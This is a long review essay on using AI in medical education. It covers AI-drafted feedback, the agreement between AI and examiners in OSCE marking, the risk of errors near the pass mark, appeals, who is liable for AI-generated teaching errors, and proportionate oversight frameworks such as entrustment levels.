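A trial at Yale shows how well teachers check AI-drafted feedback under good conditions. Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues report it in *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*. At a workshop in spring 2025, first-year students interviewed actors playing patients, and thirteen teachers gave spoken feedback and later wrote it up. For seven of the teachers, chosen at random, software transcribed the session and GPT-4o summarised what they had said. They edited the summary before submitting it.

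The researchers compared eight of the unedited summaries with the transcripts. Of 117 statements, eight misrepresented what had happened and two described events that had not happened. The teachers corrected seven of the eight misrepresentations but neither of the invented events. These numbers are very small, but reviewers who had not been in the room would probably miss more errors.

The students still benefited from the arrangement. Teachers with the software submitted comments on 62 of 64 students, and those without it on 32 of 38. The AI-assisted comments had a median quality score of 3 out of 5, against 2 for the others, though raters could usually tell which comments were AI-assisted. The software did not significantly change the teachers' workload. The teacher had already assessed the student aloud, so the software never had to make that judgment.

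### AI feedback in medical imaging

Software has to do more of the judging when it comments on a trainee's reading of a scan. In *Use of large language models for providing automated feedback*, Al-Mashhadani, Ajaz and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of such feedback up to January 2026 and found 1,003 records, of which seven qualified. All seven studied radiology residents, and one also included fellows, who are further along in training. Typically, a model compared a trainee's report with a specialist's and pointed out what the trainee had missed.

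The most encouraging result came from a randomised trial with 57 trainees, in which those who used a radiology tool called RADHawk wrote reports that were about 14% more accurate and finished each case 162 seconds faster. In another study, GPT-4 missed about a fifth of the diagnoses it should have flagged. A third study compared GPT-4o's corrections with those of two radiologists. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was substantial on adding missed findings (0.72) but only fair on correcting an interpretation (0.29).

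Al-Mashhadani and colleagues give four reasons for keeping teachers involved. Teachers can

- catch hallucinations and unsafe suggestions;
- keep the feedback in line with the department's reporting standards;
- adjust it to the trainee's level;
- stop trainees from trusting the model too much.

Trainees also seem to want teachers involved in their feedback. In the one study that asked directly, 10 of 14 preferred feedback from both AI and teachers, and none preferred AI alone.

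The reasons are plausible, but the review rates the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. None of the seven studies compared teacher-checked AI feedback with unchecked AI feedback, so the review cannot show how much teachers' checking improves learning. It suggests that departments should check selected cases and set thresholds in advance for accepting the AI's feedback, revising it or passing the case to a teacher.

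### How closely AI scores match examiners' scores

Clinical courses often end with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between rooms, called stations, and face a different patient or task in each. They may also write a clinical note after each patient. *Rubrics to Prompts* (Jamieson, 2024) describes how UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas began using GPT-4 to mark these notes in autumn 2023, for 245 students at ten stations. The system cut the number of checklist items that people had to mark by an estimated 91%, and students got their results in days instead of weeks.

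The school has since used AI to mark more than 7,000 student encounters, for grades as well as for practice, according to *UTSW Pilot Surpasses 7,000 AI-Graded Encounters* from UT-REAL, a project to extend the system to other Texas medical schools. UT-REAL's *About the Project* explains that a person must review roughly the fifth of cases in which the AI is least confident, and that faculty keep final authority over grades. The other scores apparently stand unless someone questions them. Reviewing only the least confident cases saves a lot of work, but it cannot catch errors that the AI makes confidently. To catch those, people would also have to mark a random sample of the other cases.

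Other researchers have tested AI on different kinds of student work:

- At Sorbonne University, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, had three doctors and six models mark short answers about liver and digestive diseases.
- In Berlin, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, used brief case summaries that two experts had already scored.
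- In Beijing, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, had students interview a simulated patient aloud, after which a teacher and a model each scored them.
- *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compares scores for recorded station dialogues.
- In Japan, Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, compared GPT-4 with physicians on a mock consultation.

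The table also gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none.

| Study | Work marked | Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson | Notes from earlier OSCEs | GPT-4 | Up to 89.7% of items; kappa 0.79 |
| Sidali and colleagues | 902 short answers | Six models | Weighted kappa from 0.29 to 0.90 |
| Stadler and colleagues | 122 case summaries | Four models | Same score in 60% to 77% of ratings, with the best instructions |
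| Gao and colleagues | 92 spoken interviews | DeepSeek-V3 | ICC 0.51 |
| *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset* | 67 dialogues | GPT-4o-mini | ICC 0.41 |
| Yokose and colleagues | 11 consultations | GPT-4 | ICC 0.00 for the total score |

The choice of model matters a lot. On the Paris answers, Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the agreement between the doctors (0.90 to 0.92), while GPT-4o reached only about 0.3. GPT-5 did worse than an older model from the same company. Newer models may do better, but a school should test the one it plans to use on its own students' past answers.

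Agreement also varies with the type of task. In the French study, it rose to 0.85 at stations where the student talked to a patient without also having to interpret documents. In Beijing, it was 0.54 for gathering information, which teachers scored with a checklist of about 40 items, and 0.29 for communication. A model can tell from a transcript whether a student asked about smoking more easily than whether the student asked kindly.

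Some models gave scores for things they could not observe. In the Japanese study, physicians watched videos, while GPT-4 received only the transcript and the student's notes. It still scored the physical examination, and gave higher marks than the physicians did. Its median total was 30 out of 36, compared with 24 from the physicians.

Unclear marking criteria cause problems for both people and software, so replacing the marker will not fix a question whose author never decided what counts as a good answer. The two best models did worst on four of the five Paris questions on which the doctors agreed least. UT-REAL's *Reimagining OSCE Grading and Medical Education at UT Southwestern* also stresses that rubrics must be clear enough for both faculty and AI to apply consistently.

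### Why errors matter most near the pass mark

Two markers can give similar average marks but award very different grades. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT Versus Human Proctors*, Thomas, Szalacha and colleagues had GPT-4 re-mark 127 student notes that a family physician had marked out of 28. The averages differed by about one point, 24.11 for GPT-4 and 23.13 for the physician. But the share of notes that earned honours, which required 80% (22.4 points), rose from 63.8% with the physician's marks to 92.9% with GPT-4's.

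GPT-4's scores bunched together just above that line. It gave nearly everyone full credit for the treatment plan, even for requests as vague as a "panel for blood disorders". Its scores also explained less than 10% of the variation in the physician's, so lowering them all by a point would not have fixed the problem. Only one physician marked the notes and may have been strict, but a strict marker who separates strong notes from weak ones is more useful than a lenient one who does not.

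The same thing can happen even when AI and examiners agree closely. Suppose 200 students take an examination with a pass mark of 60, and every AI score is within three marks of the examiner's.

| Examiner's mark | Students | Students with a different result from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57 | 10 | 0 |
| 57 to 59 | 14 | 8 pass |
| 60 to 62 | 16 | 2 fail |
| Above 62 | 160 | 0 |

The AI and the examiner agree on 190 of the 200 results, or 95%. But the AI passed eight of the 24 students the examiner failed, or a third. Most students in any examination are far from the pass mark, so almost any marker would give them the same result, which raises the agreement figure.

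An examiner can find all ten wrong results by re-marking only the students whose AI score is between 57 and 62. A less accurate system needs a wider range. In Beijing, the teacher's score was usually between 5 marks below the AI's and 7.5 marks above it. With a pass mark of 60, an examiner would then have to re-mark everyone with an AI score from about 53 to 65. This range is only a rough guide, because almost all the Beijing scores were above 80.

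### Reasons for a human decision

Software can be unfair more consistently than people are. Teachers in Beijing noticed that the speech recognition sometimes failed on medical terms and fast speech. If it also fails on a stammer or a regional accent, every student who speaks that way loses marks at every station. A harsh human examiner affects only the students at one station, and the other examiners partly make up for it.

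A student who fails also deserves an explanation. A model can write a detailed one in seconds, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the score. Examiners may also invent reasons after the fact, but they can answer the student's questions, admit a mistake and change the mark.

Professional judgement matters most when the checklist does not cover what happened. Suppose a student earns 24 of 28 points but prescribes amoxicillin to a patient who has just mentioned a penicillin allergy, an error the checklist does not include. A model may detect the error if it is instructed to look for unsafe actions. But deciding whether the error outweighs the 24 points means judging whether the student is safe to treat patients, and the school has to defend that decision to its regulator.

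Masters and colleagues want a person to confirm that AI-generated conclusions are correct and appropriate whenever the stakes are high. For scoring in general, they would keep a person involved until models are consistently much more reliable than human markers. This standard is demanding because it would keep people involved even when they are less reliable than the models. It makes sense for decisions about progression, where a single faulty model could misjudge a whole year group, but less so for comments on a practice essay.

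### What schools lose by insisting on a person everywhere

Human marking is not very consistent either. At UT Southwestern, the agreement between trained human markers was 0.732, and UT-REAL reports 0.830 between the AI and experts. These figures come from the team that built the system, but other studies have similar findings. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* cites a study of notes by 168 medical students in which ChatGPT mis-scored 1% of checklist items and the actors who played the patients mis-scored 7.2%. In Beijing, differences between teachers explained 37% of the variation in their total scores that remained after accounting for the AI's score and the case. For communication scores, the figure was 52%.

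Examiners disagree about where the pass mark should be. In a common method, judges estimate how many barely competent students would answer each question correctly. Ten teachers did this for one examination in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, and their pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%. The average student scored about 75%, so the strictest standard would have failed far more of the class than the most lenient. Five AI models produced pass marks between 66% and 72%, but this consistency does not show that those marks were right. Because schools usually average the judges' estimates, disagreement among teachers is a reason to involve several people, not to remove them from the process.

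When teachers work without AI, students may also receive feedback late or not at all. At Yale, six of the 38 students whose teachers worked without AI received no written comments. UT Southwestern's *AI Innovations in Medical Education* (2026) reports that students often waited weeks or months for their scores before the school introduced its system. Marking time also affects which questions schools set. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments* reports that only 51% of American MD-granting schools use open-ended questions to assess medical knowledge, and that teachers consider marking time the biggest obstacle. If a school requires a person to mark every practice answer, it may end up setting only multiple-choice questions.

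Unchecked feedback may also help students even when imperfect. In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, 96.7% of students who received AI feedback after practising with virtual patients passed their OSCE, compared with 79.6% of those who did not. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

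It therefore seems reasonable to let AI comment on practice work without a teacher checking each comment, as long as staff check a sample of the comments and the scores stay out of the student's record. For graded work, a person should decide every fail and every result near a grade boundary, and mark a random sample of the rest. A person should always decide whether a student repeats a year or leaves the programme, and should base that decision on more than AI scores. Most schools are still more cautious. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a review of projects since 2022, found that all the assessment projects used AI to support examiners rather than replace them, and that few involved high-stakes examinations.

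### What a student needs in order to appeal

Masters and colleagues advise schools to be open about using AI in grading, to consider letting students opt out, and to adapt their appeals process to cover inappropriate uses of AI. They do not specify what that process should contain. A student would need at least:

- notice before the examination of which parts AI will mark and who confirms the marks;
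- the work exactly as the AI received it, including any transcript;
- the marking criteria, with the score and the reason for each item;
- a new examiner who knows the subject, did not confirm the original mark and can change it;
- a decision before the grade takes effect.

The transcript is important because it gives students evidence to challenge a mark. Suppose a student fails a station by one mark and sees that she lost a mark for not asking about allergies. She remembers asking, and the transcript shows her question as "any energies?" An examiner listens to the recording and restores the mark, and she passes. Staff should then search the other transcripts for the same mistake. Without the transcript, she would have had only her memory to set against a confidently worded explanation of why she lost the mark.

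Running the same model again should not count as an appeal, because it would probably repeat the error and make it look confirmed. In the Berlin study, the three larger models each gave a summary nearly the same score every time they rated it, even though they often disagreed with the experts. The new examiner should mark the work before seeing the AI's score, just as a reviewer should answer a question before seeing its key.

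The school also needs to be able to reconstruct how each grade was reached. UT-REAL logs each AI grading decision with the rubric version, the model's settings and its confidence score. If a school keeps only the final mark, it may be unable to tell months later whether an error came from the transcript, the criteria or the model.

If human examiners are stricter than the AI, as the physician was with the 127 notes, students who opt out of AI marking get lower marks for the same work. A school that offers the choice should have both people and the AI mark a sample of scripts, and adjust for any difference before it releases the results.

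Even a good appeals process corrects only wrongful fails, because students who wrongly pass have no reason to appeal and may not know that anything went wrong. In the invented examination, appeals could help the two students whom the AI wrongly failed but would miss the eight whom it wrongly passed. An examiner has to re-mark scores on both sides of the pass mark to find both kinds of error.

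## Who is responsible when AI-generated teaching is wrong

An appeal can restore a mark that software wrongly deducted, but it does not settle who should have prevented the mistake. Policies on AI usually say someone is "responsible", which can mean several things. A person may have a duty to check something, such as every dose in a handout against the national drug reference. A person may be accountable for the result, which means explaining an error, correcting it and accepting criticism or discipline. A person or organisation may also be legally liable, which means a court can order them to pay for the harm.

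Different people or institutions are often responsible for checking AI-generated teaching material, answering for the course and paying damages. A course director who asks a colleague to check a handout is still accountable for the course. If an error in the handout leads to an injury and a court awards damages, the university may have to pay, because employers are often liable for mistakes that staff make in their work.

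The American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM) publishes AI-assisted model policies that medical schools can adapt. AACOM's *AI Governance* page says that Google's NotebookLM helped draft them from more than 50 sources, and that the authors edited the drafts and "take full responsibility" for their accuracy. But AACOM's *AI Hub Terms of Use* (2026) offer the same templates "as is", with no warranty of accuracy and no liability for losses. Schools must also cover AACOM's costs if their use of a template leads to a claim against it. A school that copied a mistake could ask the authors to explain it but would probably get no compensation.

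### What the AACOM policies and the IACAI matrix assign

AACOM's policies mostly assign accountability. Its *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME* (undergraduate medical education) requires students to disclose how they used AI in coursework where a teacher allows it, and makes them "solely responsible" for finding and correcting any resulting errors. A sample email announcing the matching faculty policy encourages teachers and clinical supervisors to draft lesson plans and cases with AI, and holds them "fully responsible" for checking the facts in any AI-generated material they distribute.

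Students should not be held solely responsible for catching errors in AI-generated teaching. If a teacher sets an assignment that requires a particular chatbot, the teacher and whoever approved it share some responsibility for what it tells students. Even final-year medical students often miss a chatbot's errors, so a first-year student can hardly be the only safeguard.

AACOM's *Institutional AI Governance and Oversight Policy Template* gives the school a larger role. A committee keeps an inventory of AI tools and assesses each one for privacy, bias, patient safety and legal compliance before the school adopts it. Users still "remain fully accountable" for their work and their clinical decisions. The template does not specify what the committee is accountable for if it approves a poor tool.

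The International Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence (IACAI), which the AAMC convened with medical education associations from several regions, assigns tasks instead. AAMC's *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026) is a matrix of recommendations for medical educators, with separate columns for individuals, schools, professional organisations and international consortia. It also has a version for learners. The table below combines the tasks from both versions that are most relevant to errors.

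| Who | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Students | Check output against authoritative sources; consult teachers or clinical supervisors; prefer approved tools |
| Educators | Check output against sources and for consistency; ask colleagues when unsure; watch for problems during use |
| Schools | Select tools for accuracy and other qualities; train staff; review tools periodically; set up ethics review; let people report concerns and protect those who do |
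| National and professional bodies | Develop standards; share lists of vetted tools; help schools negotiate with vendors together |

Under the matrix, a teacher can verify AI output properly only if the school has chosen a reasonable tool and provided training. But the matrix does not specify who is responsible for an error when the school has not done this. AACOM names who is responsible but does not guarantee them what they need. A school that adopts AACOM's wording could add the school's tasks from the matrix as conditions, so that a teacher is fully responsible only if the school has met them.

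Both documents are advisory. In accredited continuing education in the United States, the ACCME holds the education provider, rather than the individual teacher, fully responsible for content.

### What developers should promise in a contract

The IACAI matrix has no column for developers, although it recommends that professional bodies press them for accurate and transparent products. AACOM's institutional template doesn't require suppliers to announce changes to their models. EU law places its heaviest duties on developers of high-risk systems, a category that usually excludes practice tutors. Whether a school hears about a new model therefore depends largely on its contract with the supplier.

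A useful contract would require the developer to

- name the language model and version, and give perhaps 30 days' notice of any change;
- let the school run its own test conversations before students get the new version, and keep the old one if the new one does worse;
- report serious errors that other customers have found;
- supply the records the school needs to find affected students;
- pay for corrections if an error follows a change it did not announce.

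A company that builds a tutor on another company's model can give schools notice only if the other company notifies it first, so a school should also ask about the arrangement between the two companies. A single nursing school may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, which is a good reason for schools to negotiate together.

Developers will also face liability under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies cannot limit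 this liability by contract.

Two of the directive's principles apply well to AI tutors. A product counts as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, so a developer cannot argue that its responsibility ended on the day of sale. A warning is not enough to make a defective product safe, so a banner saying that AI makes mistakes would not by itself protect the developer.

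The directive covers death, injury, medically certified psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. A student who has to repeat a year after revising with a faulty AI tutor could not claim under it, and neither could a school that spends 50 staff hours correcting what the tutor told students. The school would have to rely mainly on its contract, so the clause on paying for corrections matters.

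### What clinical supervisors can answer for

Clinical supervisors have a narrower responsibility, for what students do with patients. They didn't choose the school's AI tutor, and they can't correct everything students have learned from it. AACOM's institutional template requires a qualified physician to verify the AI's recommendation at set points in clinical decisions that AI has influenced. A supervisor can do this only if the student mentions that AI was involved.

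Schools and hospitals also need to tell each other their rules. According to George Washington University's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the MD Program*, clinical sites may have their own restrictions, which students and staff must follow there. A student who moves between three hospitals in a year may work under three sets of rules, and it would be unfair to discipline them for breaking a rule nobody had explained.

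### Invented case: a wrong dose in an approved handout

A lecturer at a nursing school has a chatbot draft a handout on drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The draft gives the dose of methotrexate as 15 mg once a day. It should be once a week, and taking it daily can kill. The lecturer approves the handout, and 90 students download it.

Under AACOM's wording, the lecturer is fully responsible. That is fair if the lecturer had an hour for the handout and access to a drug reference, because looking up each dose is a basic check. It is less fair if the course director sent 40 handouts on Thursday for use on Monday and the lecturer specializes in wound care. In that case, the lecturer could have said that the deadline was impossible and should still help correct the error, but the course director is more responsible, having set the deadline and chosen the reviewer. The chatbot's developer bears little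 responsibility, because the school chose a general tool and treated its output as a draft.

Students carry the least responsibility, even where policies sound strict, because a school cannot reasonably blame them for trusting a document it told them to trust. Campbell University's *Ethical and Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) makes students "fully responsible" for inaccurate content. It also requires them to prioritize course materials, their instructor's guidance and peer-reviewed literature when AI output conflicts with other sources. Under this policy, a student whose own chatbot gives the correct weekly dose should still believe the handout. The policy does not explain what to do if the handout and the literature disagree.

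The closest court rulings are about print rather than AI. In 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and had a severe skin reaction. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, so the publisher was not liable without fault. The reader could still try to sue for carelessness.

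The new directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and the methotrexate handout would presumably count as information. A patient harmed because a nurse followed the handout from memory would probably have to prove that someone was careless, and the review record would be important evidence.

Brenda Lee Jones, a nursing student, was injured when she followed a nursing textbook's advice on constipation and gave herself a hydrogen peroxide enema. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), a US federal court in Maryland ruled that the publisher owed her no duty over the book's content. The publisher had neither written that section nor checked its accuracy. The court also refused to make the publisher liable without fault, partly because that could discourage free expression. It did not decide her claim against the book's author.

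Under this reasoning, a publisher that reviews content for accuracy may take on responsibility for it, so publishers could be better off checking nothing. A school probably could not avoid liability in the same way, because the court said a publisher would be liable for its own employees, unlike outside authors, and schools generally employ the lecturers who write their handouts. The ruling comes from a single trial court, and it is uncertain how courts would apply it to text that a chatbot drafted.

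### Invented case: a tutor that gets worse after an update

A pharmacy school licenses an AI tutor, which answers 196 of 200 test questions correctly in September. In November the developer replaces the language model without telling the school, and the tutor starts giving adult doses for some children's medicines. A student reports a suspicious answer three weeks later. When staff repeat the test, the tutor answers 181 questions correctly.

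AACOM's rule that users remain fully accountable fits this case badly. The users were students who asked questions because they did not know the answers, and no lecturer saw the replies before the students did. The developer had the most control and was the only party that knew about the change. If the contract required notice, the developer breached it, and the school may be able to recover its costs.

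If the contract did not mention updates, the school has to explain to students why it bought the tutor on those terms. Whatever the contract says, the school is also accountable for the three weeks, because a short weekly test would probably have revealed the problem within days. A school could follow AACOM's template and still miss the problem, because the template's committee evaluates tools before adoption. The periodic reviews in the IACAI matrix would help only if they were frequent.

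If a student in the EU relied on one of these answers and a child was injured, the child's family might claim against the developer under the new directive, provided the tutor reached the market after the rules took effect. The developer would probably argue that a wrong dose is information, like the horseradish advice. The family would argue that the software itself malfunctioned, and that the directive keeps manufacturers liable when a product they designed unexpectedly develops harmful behaviour. Either argument could succeed. The family would also have to show that the tutor caused the injury, even though a prescriber, a pharmacist and the student's supervisor could each have stopped the dose.

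### Invented case: an error that reaches the ward

A third-year medical student revises at home with a free chatbot that the school has not approved. It wrongly tells him that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. On the ward, a patient going home on warfarin asks what to take for back pain, and the student recommends ibuprofen.

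The student is accountable for advising a patient without asking his supervisor, just as he would be if he had misremembered a lecture. Using an unapproved tool may also break the school's rules. The University at Buffalo's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Policy for Medical Students in the Medical Curriculum*, for example, names two approved tools and makes students responsible for inaccuracies that result from using AI. But the patient faces the same risk whichever tool the student used. The school would bear more responsibility if it had approved the chatbot.

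The supervisor's responsibility depends on whether the student spoke first to the supervisor or to the patient. If the student suggested ibuprofen to the supervisor, the supervisor should have caught the error. If he spoke to the patient while the supervisor was at another bed, the supervisor could not have checked the advice, but would have to explain whether the student was ready to see patients alone and knew not to advise them. Either way, someone qualified must contact the patient immediately, before anyone decides who is to blame.

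The school could not have reviewed the private chatbot, but it could have offered students a better one. A school that forbids outside tools without supplying its own has a weaker case for blaming the student alone.

Strict punishment could also hide the source of the error. A student who expects discipline for using a banned chatbot may say he forgot, and staff will not learn that the chatbot could be misleading his classmates. The IACAI matrix for learners recommends putting education before punishment and matching consequences to severity and intent. A school could discipline the student for advising the patient without permission but promise not to punish him for naming the chatbot.

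### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Madeleine Clare Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters, yet newspapers blamed human error in their headlines.

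Another example is the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot gave control back to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people handle sudden handovers poorly. Under that standard, if the autopilot hands over as designed and the plane crashes, only the pilot can have failed.

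An AI product sold "for use with faculty review" could have the same effect on a teacher. Once everyone assumes a reviewer will catch errors, any error that reaches students looks like the reviewer's failure, however many errors the product makes.

The idea applies well to the wound care lecturer with 40 handouts. The lecturer's name is on the approval form, but someone else chose the reviewer and set the deadline. If the school concludes that the lecturer "failed to follow the review policy" and keeps the same deadlines, blaming the lecturer has protected a bad process from criticism.

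Lack of training can put teachers in the same position. *Knowledge and Perception of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Education* reports a survey at an osteopathic school in which 60% of teachers had no formal training in AI and 60% used it to write practice questions. The percentages would fit a group of only 15 teachers, so they may not be typical. AACOM's training module, *Responsible Use of AI in Medical Education*, says teachers need not be AI specialists but makes them responsible for accurate and safe content. That is reasonable for a handout, where a pharmacologist can look up every dose, but less so for an AI tutor, where errors may come from how the software searches its documents.

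A lecturer who had an hour to check a handout and a drug reference to check it against, but approved it unread, is not in a moral crumple zone. Lecturers also tend to have more control than pilots in an emergency, since they can ask a colleague or postpone a handout. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, but objects to explanations that consider only those actions.

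Her evidence is also limited, because she relies on a few famous accidents and studies how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in America, rather than legal liability. An error in a handout rarely makes the news, so blame inside a university department may work differently.

Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the 1980s, this radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. Investigators had by then traced them to the software, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. A school would likewise do well to find out how an error got through before it blames anyone.

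### The risk that nobody checks

Moving responsibility from teachers to "the school" creates a different danger. The lecturer and the second reviewer may each assume that the other checks the methotrexate dose, and the committee that approved the chatbot may assume that both do. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the Therac-25 that it was hard to tell who was responsible.

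The best defence of AACOM's blunt wording is that a lecturer who expects to be held personally responsible for a dose they teach is probably more likely to look it up. But accountability cannot give a lecturer more time or knowledge of an unfamiliar specialty.

A school can avoid both dangers by naming one person to do each check and another who must make that check possible. For example, the lecturer looks up the doses, and the course director provides the time to do so and is responsible if it wasn't enough. Des Moines University's *Detailed Guidelines for Faculty Use of Generative AI* include part of this arrangement. Teachers must critically review AI-generated questions and grading, and the university promises them training and continuing support, but does not promise them time.

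The approval form can also record what the reviewer did, such as "doses checked against the national drug reference; images not checked". If an image later proves wrong, the form shows that the reviewer did not check it, and the course director has to explain why the handout was still used. Reviewers must be free to write "not reviewed" without a penalty. A lecturer who had that option and enough time to review, but signed without reading, has little reason to object to being blamed.

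## How programmes organise oversight and match it to the stakes

A lecturer has time to check every dose in a handout only if the department does not spend that time on less important material. Suppose a nursing department has 60 hours a year for reviewing AI output and expects 600 items: 300 notices and reformatted slides, 240 practice questions and 60 examination questions. If reviewers divide the time equally, each item gets six minutes, which is more than a notice about a room change needs but too little for an examination question. Reviewers in Hong Kong needed nine minutes per question, and a graded question should have two reviewers.

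The department could instead allow one minute for each notice or slide, nine for each practice question and 18 for each examination question. That takes 5 + 36 + 18 = 59 hours, and each examination question gets three times as much time as before.

Some schools already have a general rule that oversight should match the stakes. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, a policy at the American medical school WMed, requires review and oversight to be proportionate to an activity's potential impact. Staff still have to decide what is proportionate for a quiz or a simulated patient, and several groups have proposed scales to help them.

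### The six levels of entrustment

In clinical training, entrustment means granting responsibility in steps, according to ability, risk and supervision. A student nurse watches injections, then gives them with a supervisor at the bedside, and later with a supervisor down the corridor. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*. They rate the function rather than the tool, so one chatbot can be at level 1 when formatting a timetable and at level 4 when drafting a question bank.

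| Level | Role of the AI | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excluded | Unreviewed decisions on admission, grades, professionalism or progression | Not allowed |
| 1 | Clerical assistant | Formatting, summarising, translating, drafting low-stakes material | A person reviews the output; no sensitive data unless the school has approved the tool |
| 2 | Learning aid | Explanations, self-quizzing, study plans, formative feedback | Students learn to verify output and record significant help |
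| 3 | Simulator or coach | Simulated patients, debriefing questions | Teachers define the scenario, review output and monitor whether it helps students reason and communicate |
| 4 | Co-designer | Cases, question banks, marking rubrics | Experts validate the material; staff check for bias, track versions and keep records |
| 5 | Decision support | Identifying students who may need help; summarising evidence for a progression committee | Local testing, transparency, an audit trail, an accountable person and a way to appeal |

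The levels are ordered by how directly an unreviewed error would harm a student's progression, the fairness of an assessment or a patient. Level 0 is outside this order and contains the riskiest uses, despite its low number.

Level 2 is the weak point of the six-level scale. It treats a tutor that explains insulin doses as a learning aid, so the main safeguard is that students check its answers, and students often miss AI errors. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* instead sorts uses into three risk classes. Its high-risk class includes any safety-sensitive tool that learners use without immediate faculty review, which would cover the insulin tutor. This approach seems to fit the evidence on missed errors better. A school that adopts the six levels should at least have staff read a sample of the tutor's conversations.

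Patil and colleagues also offer a simpler matrix, which compares the educational stakes with how much the AI does on its own:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Disclosure and ordinary faculty review | Validation, records and an accountable reviewer |
| AI acts with more autonomy | Monitoring for overreliance | Restriction or formal governance |

The matrix and the levels don't always match. The matrix lists practice questions as low-stakes work that needs only ordinary review, while question banks are at level 4 and need expert validation. A department could settle this by considering each question's content and use. A practice question about insulin needs expert validation, and so does any question that might later count towards a grade.

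Patil and colleagues identify an important limit to comparing AI tools with trainees. Supervisors come to trust trainees because they learn from correction and remain morally accountable for the outcome. An AI tool does neither, and it may get worse without warning when the developer updates the model. A school should therefore treat a rating as valid only for the version it tested.

### Earlier and rival proposals

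The idea of entrusting tasks to AI in health education goes back at least to *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, which appeared online in November 2024. They proposed judging whether a tool is trustworthy enough for a task by its ability, integrity and benevolence. For software that screens medical school applications, one of their examples, ability would mean screening accurately, and integrity would mean being transparent about things like its sources and biases. Benevolence means alignment with ethical principles. Since software has no intentions, judging its benevolence means judging what its designers wanted it to do.

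Gin and colleagues also recognised that a tool can't be judged on its own qualities alone. A passage quoted in *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* adds the context of use, the user's accountability, and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users. Patil and colleagues go further and start from the tool's function. This is more practical for a school, which knows what it wants the tool to do but usually has little information about how the developer trained the model.

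*SCALES-AI*, a proposal from emergency medicine, keeps the three qualities and adds equity. Staff rate a tool for a particular task from 0 to 5, and the rating determines how closely they supervise and how often they audit it. They rate it again whenever the model, its instructions, its source documents or the relevant guidelines change. The top rating of 5 means full autonomy for low-stakes tasks, but level 5 in the model by Patil and colleagues requires the most governance. A school that mixed up the two scales could give the least supervision to the uses that need the most, so forms should describe the required oversight in words as well as giving a number.

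Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Generative AI in psychiatric education*, propose a model with four tiers:

- In direct supervision, learners discuss AI output with a supervisor during ordinary teaching.
- In structured review, supervisors periodically read learners' logs.
- In a periodic audit, the programme examines AI use across whole groups of learners.
- An emergency override is a protocol for dealing with potentially harmful recommendations.

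These are ways of checking rather than levels of risk, and a programme can use all four at once. For example, a supervisor might discuss with a student the diagnoses an AI tool suggested for a man who hears voices. If the tool also advised stopping the man's lithium immediately, the override protocol would apply.

Psychiatry particularly needs such discussion because few laboratory tests or scans could contradict a wrong answer. But Zhou and colleagues start from the principle that nobody should accept any AI output without critical evaluation, so their model gives little help in deciding which uses need less checking. It works better alongside a risk scale. They also want to avoid surveillance of private study, which is hard if supervisors read learners' logs from anything other than set exercises.

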